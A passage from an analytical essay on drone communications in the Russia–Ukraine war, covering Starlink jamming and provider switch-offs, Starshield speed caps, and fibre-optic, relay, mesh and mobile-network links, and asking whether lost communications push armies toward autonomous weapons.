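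If the terminal sends 3 watts through an antenna with a gain of 2,000, and the jammer sends 60 watts through a dish with a gain of 10,000, the jamming is 100 times (20 decibels) stronger than the terminal's signal when both are inside the satellite's receiving beam. But the satellite steers its beams. When it points one at a terminal far from the jammer, its antenna might receive 1,000 times less from the jammer's direction, which would leave the jamming 10 decibels weaker than the signal. A jammer on the ground can therefore stop a satellite from receiving signals from terminals near the jammer while the satellite still serves terminals elsewhere.

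When a jammer is aimed at the satellite, the drone needs a second satellite that the enemy is not jamming. Moving the controller closer to the drone does not help. A large constellation often has another satellite in view, so the jamming crew must track satellites as they pass and have enough dishes for the ones the drone could use.

Such a jammer directly disrupts only the video, since commands reach the drone on other frequencies. But the connection depends on constant replies from the terminal, so the operator would probably soon lose both the video and the ability to send commands.

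### From 2022 to the February switch-off

Starlink became essential to Ukraine after Russian strikes damaged its ground networks in 2022. *Stars and Signals* (2026), a Small Wars Journal article by two instructors at the US Army War College, reports that SpaceX restricted some military uses early on, including on Ukrainian drones. The company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that Starlink "was never intended to be weaponized". Ukraine still acquired hundreds of thousands of terminals, according to *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026). Reports emerged in 2024 that Russian troops were using terminals brought in through third countries and registered to front men.

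Russian units also fitted the terminals to attack drones, and did so much more often from late 2025. Early versions of the Shahed, the Iranian-designed drone that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities, flew a programmed GPS route to fixed coordinates, and nobody could correct their course. With Starlink, a pilot could watch live video and steer the drone until impact. On 27 January 2026, three Shaheds, reportedly carrying Starlink, hit a passenger train in Kharkiv Oblast and killed six people. Kostyantyn Kryvolap, a former aviation test engineer, told Euromaidan Press that fewer than 10% of Russian drones had the terminals, but that these carried out the most damaging strikes.

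The Shahed's history bears on the alternatives premise. For years Russia fired thousands of Shaheds that had no communications link and could not choose targets, so such a weapon was clearly worth having. Russia still smuggled in Starlink terminals so that human pilots could guide the drones to moving targets such as trains, which a drone flying to fixed coordinates cannot hit.

Ukraine's defence minister at the time, Mykhailo Fedorov, called these drones resistant to electronic warfare and asked SpaceX for help stopping them, rather than relying on Ukraine's many jammers. In early February, SpaceX started deactivating every terminal in Ukraine that was not on a whitelist, which Ukraine compiled from a military communications platform and a civilian one. According to Kolomychenko, the company also began to shut down terminals travelling faster than 90 kilometres an hour, to prevent their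 use on attack drones.

Reports differ on how badly the switch-off hurt Russian forces. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian communications specialist and government adviser known as "Flash", called it a catastrophe for them, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia has found way to jam Starlink and take down Ukraine's drones* describes a collapse of Russian command and control across the front. Kolomychenko expected inconvenience and inefficiency but no collapse, because Russian troops still had military radios and fibre-optic cables laid behind the lines. The army instructors in Small Wars Journal report that Russian drone activity fell sharply on the supply routes around Pokrovsk, and that Ukrainians could move more easily within days. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, found that the switch-off was still disrupting Russian drone operations along the front on 26 February (ISW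 2026).

Losing Starlink seems most likely to have caused lasting disruption to Russia's drones while leaving its other means of command intact. It is hard to say how much of the disruption came from Starlink alone, because on 10 February Russia's internet censor slowed down Telegram, the messaging app through which many Russian units shared coordinates and drone video. To regain access to Starlink, some Russians tried to recruit Ukrainians to register smuggled terminals for them. Ukraine exploited this by charging Russian users fake activation fees, collecting their locations and then striking them.

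### Russia's satellite jammer

By June 2026 Russia had a jammer to use against Ukrainian drones that rely on Starlink. The Volna Kupol Garant ("Wave Dome Guarantor") points dish antennas at passing satellites and transmits at 14 to 14.5 gigahertz, the band in which the satellites receive signals from terminals, so it jams the satellite's receiver rather than the drone's. Beskrestnov says that eight dishes can "deafen" a satellite and disrupt terminals over about 20 square kilometres (The Insider, *Russia launches mass production of electronic warfare systems to counter Starlink*, 2026).

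Sources differ on the number of antennas. Euromaidan Press describes six trailers with dishes that jam eight channels at once. Eight equal channels in the 500-megahertz band would each be 62.5 megahertz wide, so there may be one dish per channel, with two dishes on some trailers. If it takes all eight to jam one satellite, a terminal with another satellite in view should be able to switch to it. The jammer's success would then depend partly on how quickly the network makes the switch.

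Ukraine's security service and its 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment destroyed the first of these systems on 14 June. In early July, the regiment's commanders and pilots told Reuters that Russia was installing jammers near towns and military sites. By then Ukraine had found ten systems designed to block Starlink and destroyed two, one within hours of finding it. A crew commander said that the regiment's Starlink drones flew without problems as soon as the jammer was hit. This is good evidence that the jammer had worked, and that its effect was local and ended when it was destroyed.

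In late August the Russian state news agency TASS announced mass production of the jammers. Its defence industry source claimed that several systems could close off a whole region and that dozens could make Starlink temporarily collapse. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War judged this an exaggeration. Anton Zemlianyi of the Ukrainian Security and Cooperation Center told The Insider he expected Russia to place the jammers around critical sites because it could not afford continuous cover over large areas. This fits the physics, because even dozens of jammers would drown out only the signals from terminals around them, unless the satellites' antennas are much worse at rejecting jamming than the small reported coverage implies.

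Ukrainian troops nevertheless told the Spanish newspaper *El Mundo* in August that such jammers were making Starlink less effective. One of them, Ihor Lutsenko, thought the most reliable answer was for Ukraine to build its own satellite network. Zemlianyi and Samuel Bendett, of the American research organisation CNA, both accept that the system has worked on parts of the front, and the sceptics mainly doubt that it can work everywhere.

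Russia then made the jammers harder to find. At the beginning of November, Beskrestnov warned that there were more of them and that they no longer looked like six trailers standing side by side (Mukhina, 2026, *The days are long gone when EW complex looked like six trailers*). He now put each jammer's coverage at about 25 square kilometres. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал's *Россия усиливает РЭБ против Starlink* (2026) relayed his claim that Russia had covered nearly all its important sites at the front and in Crimea. Beskrestnov was telling drone crews where to look for jammers, so he had reason to stress the danger, and nobody has published how many drones the jammers have brought down. Even so, this is a much wider deployment than the ten systems of July.

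### The price of a jamming belt

Each system costs about $1.5 million and covers 20 square kilometres, a circle with a radius of about 2.5 kilometres. In The Insider, Thomas Withington of RUSI called that "nothing" for the money and pointed out that a drone can fly around the area.

A continuous belt of systems would leave no way around it. Covering a 1,000-kilometre front to a depth of 20 kilometres, an area of 20,000 square kilometres, would take 1,000 systems at 20 square kilometres each and cost $1.5 billion. Because circles leave gaps unless they overlap, full coverage would take about 1,200 systems and cost $1.8 billion. At Beskrestnov's newer figure of 25 square kilometres per system, the total without overlap falls to 800 systems and $1.2 billion.

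A state at war can afford $1.5 billion. That is less than a twentieth of the roughly €30 billion Ukraine allocated to buy 9 million drones in 2026, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Withington's objection to the price is therefore weaker than it sounds. Protecting the jammers from attack is a harder problem than paying for them.

Like any jammer, each system reveals its position when it transmits, and Bendett calls it a "powerful beacon". It is also not mobile, so once Ukraine has located one, a person can enter its coordinates into a weapon that needs no link during the attack. If a belt of 1,000 systems lost a tenth of them each month, Russia would have to replace 100 systems a month for $150 million, as well as their crews, but by July Ukraine had found only ten systems in total.

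Ukraine could count only the Russian jammers it had found, so two losses out of ten do not give a loss rate. It has kept hunting them and announced another hit in occupied Donetsk Oblast on 10 November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit a Russian Starlink jammer in occupied Donetsk Oblast*). But the number in service still seems to have grown, so Russia is probably building them faster than Ukraine destroys them. Camouflage and wider spacing may also slow the losses.

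The evidence so far is more consistent with jammers protecting individual sites than with jammers blocking Starlink along a whole front. A drone cannot fly around a jammer placed beside its target, but at 160 kilometres an hour it would lose its link only 2.5 kilometres from the target, 56 seconds before impact.

### Denial by the provider

Ukraine's worst Starlink failure of 2026 came from a speed limit on its own terminals, not from Russian jamming. SpaceX had used a similar limit in February to stop Russian drones. On the night before 14 October, moving Ukrainian drones and vehicles began to lose their connection to Starshield, the military-grade version of Starlink, and crews abandoned several missions. By the evening of 14 October, Ukraine's defence ministry reported that the terminals worked again at up to 160 kilometres an hour, though some had trouble at 110 to 120, according to the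 Ukrainian news site h.ua's *Білий дім наказав Пентагону обмежити Starshield для ЗСУ* (2026).

The speed limit lasted ten days. On 24 October, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced stable connections above 400 kilometres an hour (*Ukraine's Ministry of Defence records the restoration of Starlink/Starshield speed*, 2026). The cap was back less than three weeks later, Zoria (2026) reported in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in a speech that it applied along the whole front line and in occupied areas (The Straits Times, *Zelenskiy says restrictions still in place on Starshield, hampering operations inside Ukraine*, 2026). Kryzhanivska wrote that it covered all the territory Ukraine controls. By 27 November, it applied only over occupied territory, according to a senior member of the Ukrainian military cited by Myronyshena (2026)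 in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*.

Nobody has admitted ordering these restrictions. According to h.ua, two US officials and another Western representative told Reuters that the White House had directed the Pentagon to impose the October limit, but a senior US official said the president had never made such a request. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) also says SpaceX imposed the limit at the White House's request. NV's *ISW finds Ukraine's jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026), however, cites a Telegraph report that Musk initiated the limit himself.

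The denials also conflict. Donald Trump said that he had not made the decision and that Musk was not to blame, while Vice President JD Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk, according to ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Washington had given no order and that the provider could make such decisions under its terms of service. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the Ukrainian terminals did not have access to the military package at the time, according to h.ua's *Обмеження швидкості Starshield порушило роботу українських дронів та зв'язку на фронті* (2026). Musk said the US government controls Starshield. He also accused Ukraine of using the civilian service for lethal attacks and said this "loophole" was now closed, according to Cook's *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (2026).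 Vivdych's *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (2026) reports that Musk repeated in early December that he had restricted only Starlink.

Rubio's and Musk's statements would be consistent if SpaceX had treated the Ukrainian terminals as civilian ones and applied its civilian rules to them. In that case SpaceX would have imposed the limit, though someone in the White House could still have asked it to. SpaceX told Ukraine that the November limit was due to "some kind of technical issue". Zelenskyy did not believe this, and a technical fault would be unlikely to follow the border of occupied territory. The US government was also pressing Ukraine at the time to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. A political decision is the most plausible explanation, although the evidence does not show who made it.

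The effect on air defence is easier to measure. Ukraine's best weapon against Russia's jet-powered Shaheds is the interceptor drone, which a pilot flies into the target. It needs to fly much faster than 160 kilometres an hour, but pilots lost contact with it above that speed. Yet the share of jet drones that Ukraine brought down fell only from 77 to about 74 per cent between 14 and 24 October, according to Institute for the Study of War figures reported by NV. On 26 October, after full speed was restored, Ukraine brought down 56 of 70, or 80 per cent.

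A fall of three percentage points understates the damage, because Ukraine made up for some of the lost interceptors with gun turrets around Kyiv and with F-16 fighters, whose missiles are scarce and whose pilots take more risk when they use the cannon. Small changes in the rate also matter more when attacks are large. Ukraine's prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, expected Russia to launch up to 6,500 jet drones in November, 12 times as many as in August. At that number, a fall of three percentage points would let 195 more drones through in a month.

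By some accounts, the November limit had a greater effect. Kryzhanivska cites an Axios report that after three days every mission using the service had failed. The overall interception rate could still hold up, since other weapons also shoot down drones. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* that Ukraine brought down 77 per cent of the jet drones in one week of late November and missed 255. By then the limit seems to have covered only occupied territory, so interceptors could not meet the drones early but could still operate over Ukrainian-held land.

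Drones attacking targets in occupied territory had no such escape. Military sources told Myronyshena that some missions suffered extremely high losses and that commanders cancelled others. The affected drones included the FP-2, which carries a payload of up to 200 kilograms. According to Cook, some of Ukraine's most-used drones had to halve their speed to stay connected, which presumably gave Russian air defences more time to shoot at them. By the definitions used here, their communications were degraded, not denied, because a pilot who accepted the lower speed could still see and choose the target. Andrii Biletskyi, commander of Ukraine's Third Army Corps, said the October changes had affected military operations only briefly and had hurt civilians more.

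A provider can change the service along the entire front at once, which no jammer in the war has done. The other side has no transmitter to find and destroy, and neither frequency hopping nor a better antenna helps. The provider can also cut off service only to particular terminals, at particular speeds or in particular areas. But the party that ordered the cut can reverse it in a day, and Ukraine got its service back in October through negotiation.

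The denial premise is about an enemy cutting communications, and neither SpaceX nor the United States is Ukraine's enemy. Advocates of autonomy could widen the premise to include unreliable suppliers, and the events of October would support that. But the obvious remedy for depending on one supplier is a second connection. Russia was cut off in February, and by November it was using its own Rassvet satellites for military communications over Ukraine, according to Ukrainian military intelligence cited in *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* (Flynn, 2026). A second satellite network costs a country far more than target-recognition software, which may make autonomy attractive even where it is not the only option.

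### Outages, and Starlink in Iran

Starlink can also fail by accident. On 24 July 2025 a software fault in SpaceX's core network interrupted the service worldwide for about two and a half hours, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, Robert Brovdi, reported that it was down along the whole front. One outage of that length a year would make Starlink unavailable 0.03 per cent of the time. Crews could delay an attack until service returned, but a drone already flying on a Starlink link would lose its connection.

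The evidence from Iran concerns civilians. In January 2026, the Iranian government shut down the internet during mass protests, and people with smuggled Starlink terminals found that they worked badly. Amir Rashidi of the Miaan Group, a digital rights organisation, reported that about 30 per cent of the data sent through Starlink was being lost, and as much as 80 per cent in some places. At 30 per cent loss, a user can often still send messages and pictures by resending the lost data, but live video suffers badly.

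GPS jamming may explain some of the Iranian losses. A Starlink terminal normally uses GPS to find its position and work out which satellites to look for, so an enemy can disrupt it without jamming Starlink's own signals. The terminal can also be set to find its position from Starlink satellites alone, which removes this weakness. The variation between places suggests that the jamming was local. Jamming was easier in Iran than it has been for Russia, because the terminals were stationary in cities and the protesters could not destroy the transmitters.

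## Cables, mesh networks and relay drones

After SpaceX switched off Russia's Starlink terminals in February 2026, Russian pilots kept steering attack drones into Ukrainian cities by radio, relaying the signal from drone to drone. At the front, both armies control many of their attack drones through cables, which jammers can't affect. An army whose ordinary radios fail can try several such links before it needs a weapon that chooses its own targets, so communications denial forces weapons to be autonomous only if the enemy can cut these links too.

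### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone carries a reel of glass fibre and unwinds it in flight. Because the reel is on the drone, the drone does not have to drag the fibre it has already laid. A small converter at each end turns electrical signals into pulses of laser light. Commands travel out at one wavelength, and video comes back at another along the same fibre. Radio jamming does not affect the light, and the crew transmits no radio signal that a direction finder could detect.

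Standard fibre loses about 0.2 decibels per kilometre, so 1 per cent of the light still arrives after 100 kilometres, which is enough for a good receiver. The light travels that distance in half a millisecond. The fibre carries much more data than live video needs, and the picture stays sharp behind a hill or inside a building, where a radio link would break. 24 Канал's *Україна знайшла нове застосування для дронів на оптоволокні* (2026) describes Ukrainian crews using fibre-optic drones for ambushes. A radio drone waiting on the ground beside a road would probably lose its line of sight to the operator.

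The reels have become much longer. Tom's Hardware's *Russia has reportedly improved the range of its jam-proof optical drones* describes Russian spools of up to 65 kilometres and Ukrainian prototypes tested at up to 50. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) reports that by November 2026 a Chinese company was selling reels of 70, 80 and 100 kilometres in Russia. These sales do not prove that a drone has hit anything at such distances, and weight is a serious obstacle. A kilometre of standard fibre, a quarter of a millimetre thick with its coating, weighs about 70 grams. A drone that can lift 3 kilograms has about 1.6 left for the reel itself and the explosive if it carries 20 kilometres of fibre, and about 0.2 if it carries 40. Carrying 100 kilometres of fibre, which weighs about 7 kilograms, requires a much larger aircraft.

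The price of fibre has become a bigger problem than jamming. It rose from about $4 per kilometre in the spring of 2026 to $30 in November, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Russian state outlet Vesti (Николаев (2026), in *Стало известно, что осложнит выпуск дронов на Украине*). The Chinese company in Safronov's article charges 300 yuan (about $45) per kilometre for fibre already wound onto a reel. At these prices, twenty kilometres went from $80 to between $600 and $900. Vesti has an interest in reporting Ukraine's difficulties, but Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage* cites a Ukrainian firm that reports a tenfold rise, and attributes it to data centre construction.

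According to the same article, Russia has secured 60 million kilometres (37 million miles) of cable, enough for three million drones at 20 kilometres each. Russia is buying up Chinese fibre and pushing Ukraine out of the market, according to 15min's *Rusija masiškai superka kinišką šviesolaidį dronams ir stumia iš rinkos Ukrainą*. Ukraine's purchases are split among hundreds of firms and middlemen, which weakens its bargaining position. Russia's supply is also vulnerable because Ukrainian drones struck the country's only fibre plant in 2025, leaving it dependent on China.

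Fibre can also catch on branches and power lines, or snap in a tight turn or when a vehicle drives over it. Soldiers who find it can cut it or follow it back towards the launch site. A broken fibre cannot be repaired in flight, whereas a radio link often recovers once the drone leaves the jammed area.

Reliable hit rates for fibre drones are not public, so the best available evidence of their usefulness is how widely armies use them. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that fibre-optic drones make up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. Ukrinform's *Три хвилини на ціль* (2026) reports that the Guard's drones hit targets twice as often in 2026 as before and destroyed them more than four times as often. More drones and more experienced crews may explain much of that increase. Still, the Guard is unlikely to have switched so heavily to fibre if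 snagged and broken cables had cancelled the benefit.

Russia has responded by shooting the drones down. An air-defence platoon commander quoted in Российская газета's *Командир РФ Варяг рассказал о дронах ВСУ "Баба-яга" на оптоволокне* (2026) says his side brings down Ukraine's heavy fibre-guided bombers with machine guns, anti-aircraft guns and small attack drones. He also gives jamming an even chance of working against them, which is hard to believe unless these cable-guided drones also rely on satellite navigation or a backup radio.

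### Relay drones

A relay drone is an aircraft that passes signals between an operator and a weapon beyond direct radio range. Height is what makes it useful. Over smooth ground, the greatest distance at which two antennas have a radio line of sight is roughly:

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

- d is the distance in kilometres.
- h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres.

An antenna on a 30-metre mast can reach a drone flying at 50 metres from up to 52 kilometres away. A relay drone at 3,000 metres extends that range, because the antenna can reach the relay from up to 248 kilometres away and the relay can reach the low drone from up to 255 kilometres away. Russia used this arrangement in Kyiv in September 2026. Beskrestnov says that one jet-powered drone struck a business centre while another circled nearly three kilometres above it, relaying the pilot's signals and filming the attack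 (Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*).

Near the front, trees and ridges obstruct radio links more than the curve of the Earth does. A pilot's antenna at head height has no line of sight over a row of 20-metre trees to a drone flying 5 metres above the field behind them. A relay 300 metres up and 5 kilometres from the drone has one, provided the drone is more than about 250 metres beyond the trees.

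A relay also helps against jamming because it is closer to the drone than the operator is. In free space, a relay 3 kilometres from the drone delivers 11 times as much power (10 decibels more) as an equally strong transmitter 10 kilometres away. The jammer has to transmit more power or move closer to make up the difference.

The Ukrainian company TAF Industries sells a relay drone, the Kolibri 13″ FR1. Militarnyi's *Digital Communications and Video Frequency Selection* (2026) explains that a single digital channel connects the drone to its crew, which makes it harder for an enemy to intercept the video and locate the crew. Its link to the attack drone is still analogue. A horn antenna in the nose picks up the attack drone's video and rejects much of the noise from other directions. The manufacturer says orders are booked two months ahead.

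If the enemy shoots down the relay, every drone that depends on it loses contact with its pilot at once. The relay is exposed because it flies high and transmits throughout the attack. The cost of using relays depends on how long they last. Suppose a relay costs as much as five attack drones and supports one attack per flight. A relay that survives 20 flights adds the price of a quarter of an attack drone to each attack, while one that survives only two adds the price of two and a half. A crew can keep a spare relay in the air, but that takes another aircraft and usually more people.

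### Mesh networks

In a mesh network, radios pass each other's messages along, so that losing one need not break the connection. The drones themselves can serve as relays. Designs differ, but the routing generally works like this:

1. Each radio regularly broadcasts a short message that identifies it. Other radios within range record how well they receive it.
2. The radios exchange these records, and each one calculates which neighbour offers the best route to every other radio.
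3. A command carries the address of the drone it is meant for. Each radio along the route forwards it to the next until it arrives, and video returns in the same way.
4. If a radio's broadcasts stop, its neighbours remove it from their records and send messages by another route.

Suppose a ground station reaches an attack drone through relay A and then relay B, and a third relay, C, is within range of both A and the attack drone. If an interceptor destroys B, the pilot's video freezes until the other radios detect the loss and reroute the signal through C. Without C, the attack drone would be cut off even though A and the ground station still worked.

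Michael Bohnert of RAND, an American research organisation, told Moroziuk that a mesh is like three or four parallel lines of people passing buckets, who can also pass them between lines. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech* (2025) claims that Russian networks keep control even when 80 per cent of the drones are shot down. Whether they can depends on how many spare drones they have. If a route needs three relays in succession and each drone has a one-in-five chance of surviving, a chain with one drone in each position has a 0.8 per cent chance of surviving. The chance rises to 71 per cent with ten drones in each position, because only one of the ten has to survive.

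Every extra relay also slows the link, so the designer has to trade video quality against range. If the radios share one channel, a relay cannot send and receive at once, so two hops halve the data rate and three cut it to a third. But splitting 150 kilometres into three hops of 50 makes the signal nine times as strong at each receiver.

Russia fits mesh radios to Gerans, its version of the Shahed, and to Gerberas, cheaper drones that look similar on radar and often fly as decoys. According to *China's drone modem pipeline* (Zayakin and Ryan X, 2026), in a typical attack, drones near the border connect to ground stations in Russia or Belarus and relay the signal to others deeper inside Ukraine. A Gerbera can draw fire away from the Gerans while keeping them connected to their pilots.

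These chains now reach 150 to 175 kilometres from the farthest ground station, about twice the range recorded in 2025, partly because Russia has built new radio towers near the front and the borders (Militarnyi's *KI Insights* (2026)). This is still much less than the horizon formula allows for a high-flying relay. According to Militarnyi, the main limit is the quality and delay of the video, but delay hardly matters because most targets are stationary, such as fuel depots and railway installations. Russia has also hunted trains this way. With a half-second delay, a train travelling at 80 kilometres an hour is 11 metres ahead of where the pilot sees it, which the pilot can correct for on a straight track.

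Mesh radios cost more than the satellite terminals they replaced. *Дрони стають мережею* (Герц, 2026), an abridged translation of a report by the British consultancy Calibre Defence, puts them at $2,000 to $12,000 each, against just over $400 for a cheap Starlink terminal. Zayakin and Ryan X, posing as Russian buyers, obtained an invoice for 500 radios totalling about $2.87 million, or $5,740 each. Russia launches about 5,000 Gerans a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*. At that price, fitting a radio to every Geran would cost about $29 million a month. Russia can afford this, but it needs China to keep selling the radios.

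Neither source gives the number of drones that carry the radios. Drone traffic over Kyiv gives a rough idea of the scale, although pilots will not have steered all of those drones. *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv* (Rannou, 2026) reports that more than 630 Russian drones flew over the city between 1 August and 20 October 2026, twice as many as in the same period of 2025.

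Ukraine can look for the radios, shoot down the relays or jam the links. INFOZAHYST, a Ukrainian company, has upgraded its Pluton receiver to detect mesh radios up to 70 kilometres away, according to Militarnyi's *Pluton System Now Can Detect Mesh Networks of Russian Geran and Gerbera* (2026). That range gives 23 minutes' warning of a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour, but only eight of a jet-powered one at 500. Because the network transmits constantly, detection can also guide interceptors to its relays.

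A mesh network is harder to jam. Euromaidan Press points out that a crew would have to jam all the drones in the network to shut it down completely. But a crew protecting one building may only need to jam the attacking drone on its way down, because rerouting the signal doesn't help if noise is flooding the drone's own receiver. The mesh helps that drone only by bringing the nearest transmitter closer.

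The ground stations are another possible target, but striking some of them might mean attacking Belarus, whose own army has not joined the fighting. Yurii Ihnat, spokesman for Ukraine's air force, considers relays there entirely possible but says nobody has officially proved that they exist, and Minsk denies that they do (24 Канал's *Дрони обмінюються сигналами між собою* (2026)).

### New frequencies and phone networks

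A crew that cannot afford a new kind of link can change the frequency of its old one. Beskrestnov says in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Integrates Chinese Mesh Modems Into V2U Strike Drones* that the mesh radio on Russia's V2U attack drone works at 1,600 to 1,800 megahertz but can be retuned. The one on the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, uses 1,300 to 1,500 megahertz. UNN's *Russian forces are installing mesh modems on Molniya attack drones* adds that Molniyas also transmit ordinary analogue video so that Ukrainian crews will jam it instead of the digital control channel.

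Retuning a radio within its range has almost no drawback for the attacker. A jammer that has to cover everything from 1,300 to 1,800 megahertz, instead of one channel 20 megahertz wide, has 14 decibels less power on each frequency. Larger changes in frequency do have a drawback. The Kolibri relay offers video bands between 6 and 8 gigahertz, where fewer jammers work, but with simple antennas a link at 7.5 gigahertz is 14 decibels weaker than one at 1.5 gigahertz. Once the enemy has built jammers for the new band, the attacker loses the advantage of moving there but still has the weaker link.

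Drones can be controlled over existing phone networks. 24 Канал's *Від Білорусі до Києва* (2026) lists LTE, the 4G mobile standard, among the ways Russia controls Shaheds. A drone with a modem and a SIM card connects to the nearest phone mast, and the internet carries its video to a pilot who may be anywhere. The equipment is cheap, and the link works wherever the network has coverage. But phone masts direct their signals at people on the ground, so reception in the air is patchy, and the network over the target usually belongs to the country under attack. Its operators can block suspicious SIM cards or turn off mobile data during a raid, without needing a jammer. Turning off mobile data would also cut off residents' mobile internet, including any air-raid alerts that depend on it.

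### The links compared

| Link | Range | Bandwidth | Cost | What defeats it | Missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | Reels of up to 100 km; weight keeps most small drones to much less | More than live video needs | $30–45 per km | Snags, breaks, gunfire, fibre shortages | Front-line attacks, ambushes, targets behind cover |
| Relay drone | Tens of km at the front; more at high altitude | Live video, usually for few drones at once | A second aircraft and its crew | Shooting down the relay; jamming near the target | Low flights behind trees or hills |
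| Mesh network | 150–175 km from the last ground station | Live video, poorer with each hop | $2,000–12,000 per radio | Losing too many relays; jamming every route or the attacking drone | Strikes on cities, railways and fuel depots |
| Changed frequency | As before, or shorter in higher bands | As before | A new setting, or new radios and antennas | Jammers for the new band | Any radio-controlled attack |
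| Mobile-phone network | Wherever there is coverage | Live video where reception is good | A modem and a SIM card | The network's operator | Strikes on populated areas |

Most attacks happen within these ranges. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, says 95 per cent of its drones are used on the battlefield and the rest against Russian territory (Ukrinform's *«Мадяр»: 95% дронів використовують на полі бою* (2026)). Luftlage's *Networking the Shahed* says Russia adapted its Gerans for attacks at roughly 50 to 200 kilometres, which a mesh can largely cover. Beyond that distance, a force without satellites has to use phone networks or send its weapons to fixed coordinates.

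### Is each link only a passing advantage?

An advocate of autonomous weapons can accept all of this and reply that the enemy will catch up with each link in turn. The record since 2024 gives some support to that view:

- **November 2024:** Ukrainian military intelligence reports Chinese mesh radios in Gerbera drones. By January 2025, Ukrainian drones are filming Russian fibre-optic drones at the front.
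- **September 2025:** The wreck of a Shahed contains a mesh radio and a forward-facing camera, which would let a pilot steer it (Litnarovych (2025), in *Russia Equips Shaheds With Chinese Mesh Modems, Making Them FPV-Capable*).
- **February 2026:** SpaceX cuts off Russia's Starlink terminals. Russia concentrates on putting mesh radios on many types of drone, a change already visible at the end of 2025 (Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*).
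- **April 2026:** Kyiv, Poltava, Dnipro and Odesa are within reach of Shaheds under mesh control (NV's *Ukraine warns of Russian drones using relay networks for long-range attacks* (2026)).
- **November 2026:** Beskrestnov announces that jammers at hundreds of sites in Kyiv have forced Russia to pause and modify its Shaheds (Safronov (2026), in *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications*). Later that month, Russia steps up its use of Molniyas on fibre, flying at 50 metres (NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026)).
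- **December 2026:** Russia strikes Kyiv with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, according to Kryzhanivska.

Герц writes that Russia developed mesh control in response to the Starlink cut-off, but the finds of 2024 and 2025 show that it already had the technology. This matters for the denial premise because Russia had a second link in service before it lost Starlink, so it only needed to expand production and build towers.

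The advantages have also lasted for very different lengths of time. Russia's Starlink-guided Shaheds became common in late 2025 and lost their connection within months. Russian drones carried mesh radios for about two years before Kyiv had a city-wide defence against them. Fibre has been at the front for almost as long. It is still countered with guns, nets and scissors, and its higher price also limits its use. Wong, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, judges that jamming has a poor record as a defence because drone numbers in Ukraine have grown for three years (Wong, 2026).

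Over the same period, human control of attacks has expanded. By 2026 pilots were steering many of Russia's Shaheds, and the counter-measures had not reversed this. Ukraine's National Guard hit more targets after switching to cables, with a person watching through the camera. Noah Sylvia's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* (RUSI, November 2026) finds that AI and automation have mattered less to Ukraine's successes than connecting its separate systems.

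The December attack on Kyiv is the best evidence for the denial premise. It came a month after news of the jammers, in the city where Ukraine had tried hardest to cut the links, as we would expect if the premise were true. But Russia had been developing such systems since 2023, well before Kyiv's jammers existed, and Kryzhanivska's description covers drones that only navigate without satellites as well as designs that can select their own targets. One attack cannot show which of these Russia needed, or whether it will return to piloted drones once it has modified its radios.

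The rising number of piloted attacks is also imperfect evidence, because both armies fly far more drones than they did in 2024. Successes can increase even while jamming defeats a growing share of flights. The number of attacks that failed because the pilot lost contact would test the premise more directly, but nobody has published it.

A replacement link can also arrive too late for a particular battle. Russian drone operations were still suffering three weeks after the Starlink cut-off, even though Russia had mesh radios to fall back on. Weapons that needed no link would have given some advantage to an army that had to attack in those weeks. That advantage might not have lasted, because the enemy can use decoys, smoke and camouflage against target-recognition software. A crew whose software is fooled has to wait for an update, much as a jammed crew waits for a new radio.

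## Military plans for lost communications

Armed forces also plan for the hours or weeks when a link is down and no replacement is ready. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (2024), by McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, most of them from the US Army's research laboratory, uses a common American abbreviation for these conditions, DDIL. It stands for denied, degraded, intermittent and limited communications, and some communication is still possible in all of these conditions except the first.

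Michael Posey and David Zesinger of the US Army War College write in Small Wars Journal that electronic warfare "rarely produces continuous denial across the spectrum" and usually causes short, local failures. If communications are only interrupted, a commander doesn't have to settle everything before launch, as total silence would require. The weapon can wait for the next contact, or the commander can send it a decision while the link still works. Posey and Zesinger advise NATO forces to treat degraded communications as normal and to look for periods when they can win control of the airwaves in one place for one mission.

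Militaries can expect interruptions more easily than they can train for them. According to *Spectrum Contested Environments* (Tsirlis, 2020), the US Marine Corps' 2019 planning guidance warned that enemies would attack, degrade or deny its networks. But the Marines had come to rely far more on those networks since 2002, when a rifle company had five VHF radios. By 2020 almost every marine carried some communications device, although the written doctrine had not changed. Infantry battalions also had no equipment of their own for detecting interference, so a unit might learn it was being jammed only when it lost contact.

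*DoD's JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command*, published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, expresses doubt that US networks could reliably connect every sensor, weapon and commander in a war with China. It recommends adjusting who commands which forces according to who can communicate with them, and sharing information again when contact returns.

### Acting on the commander's intent

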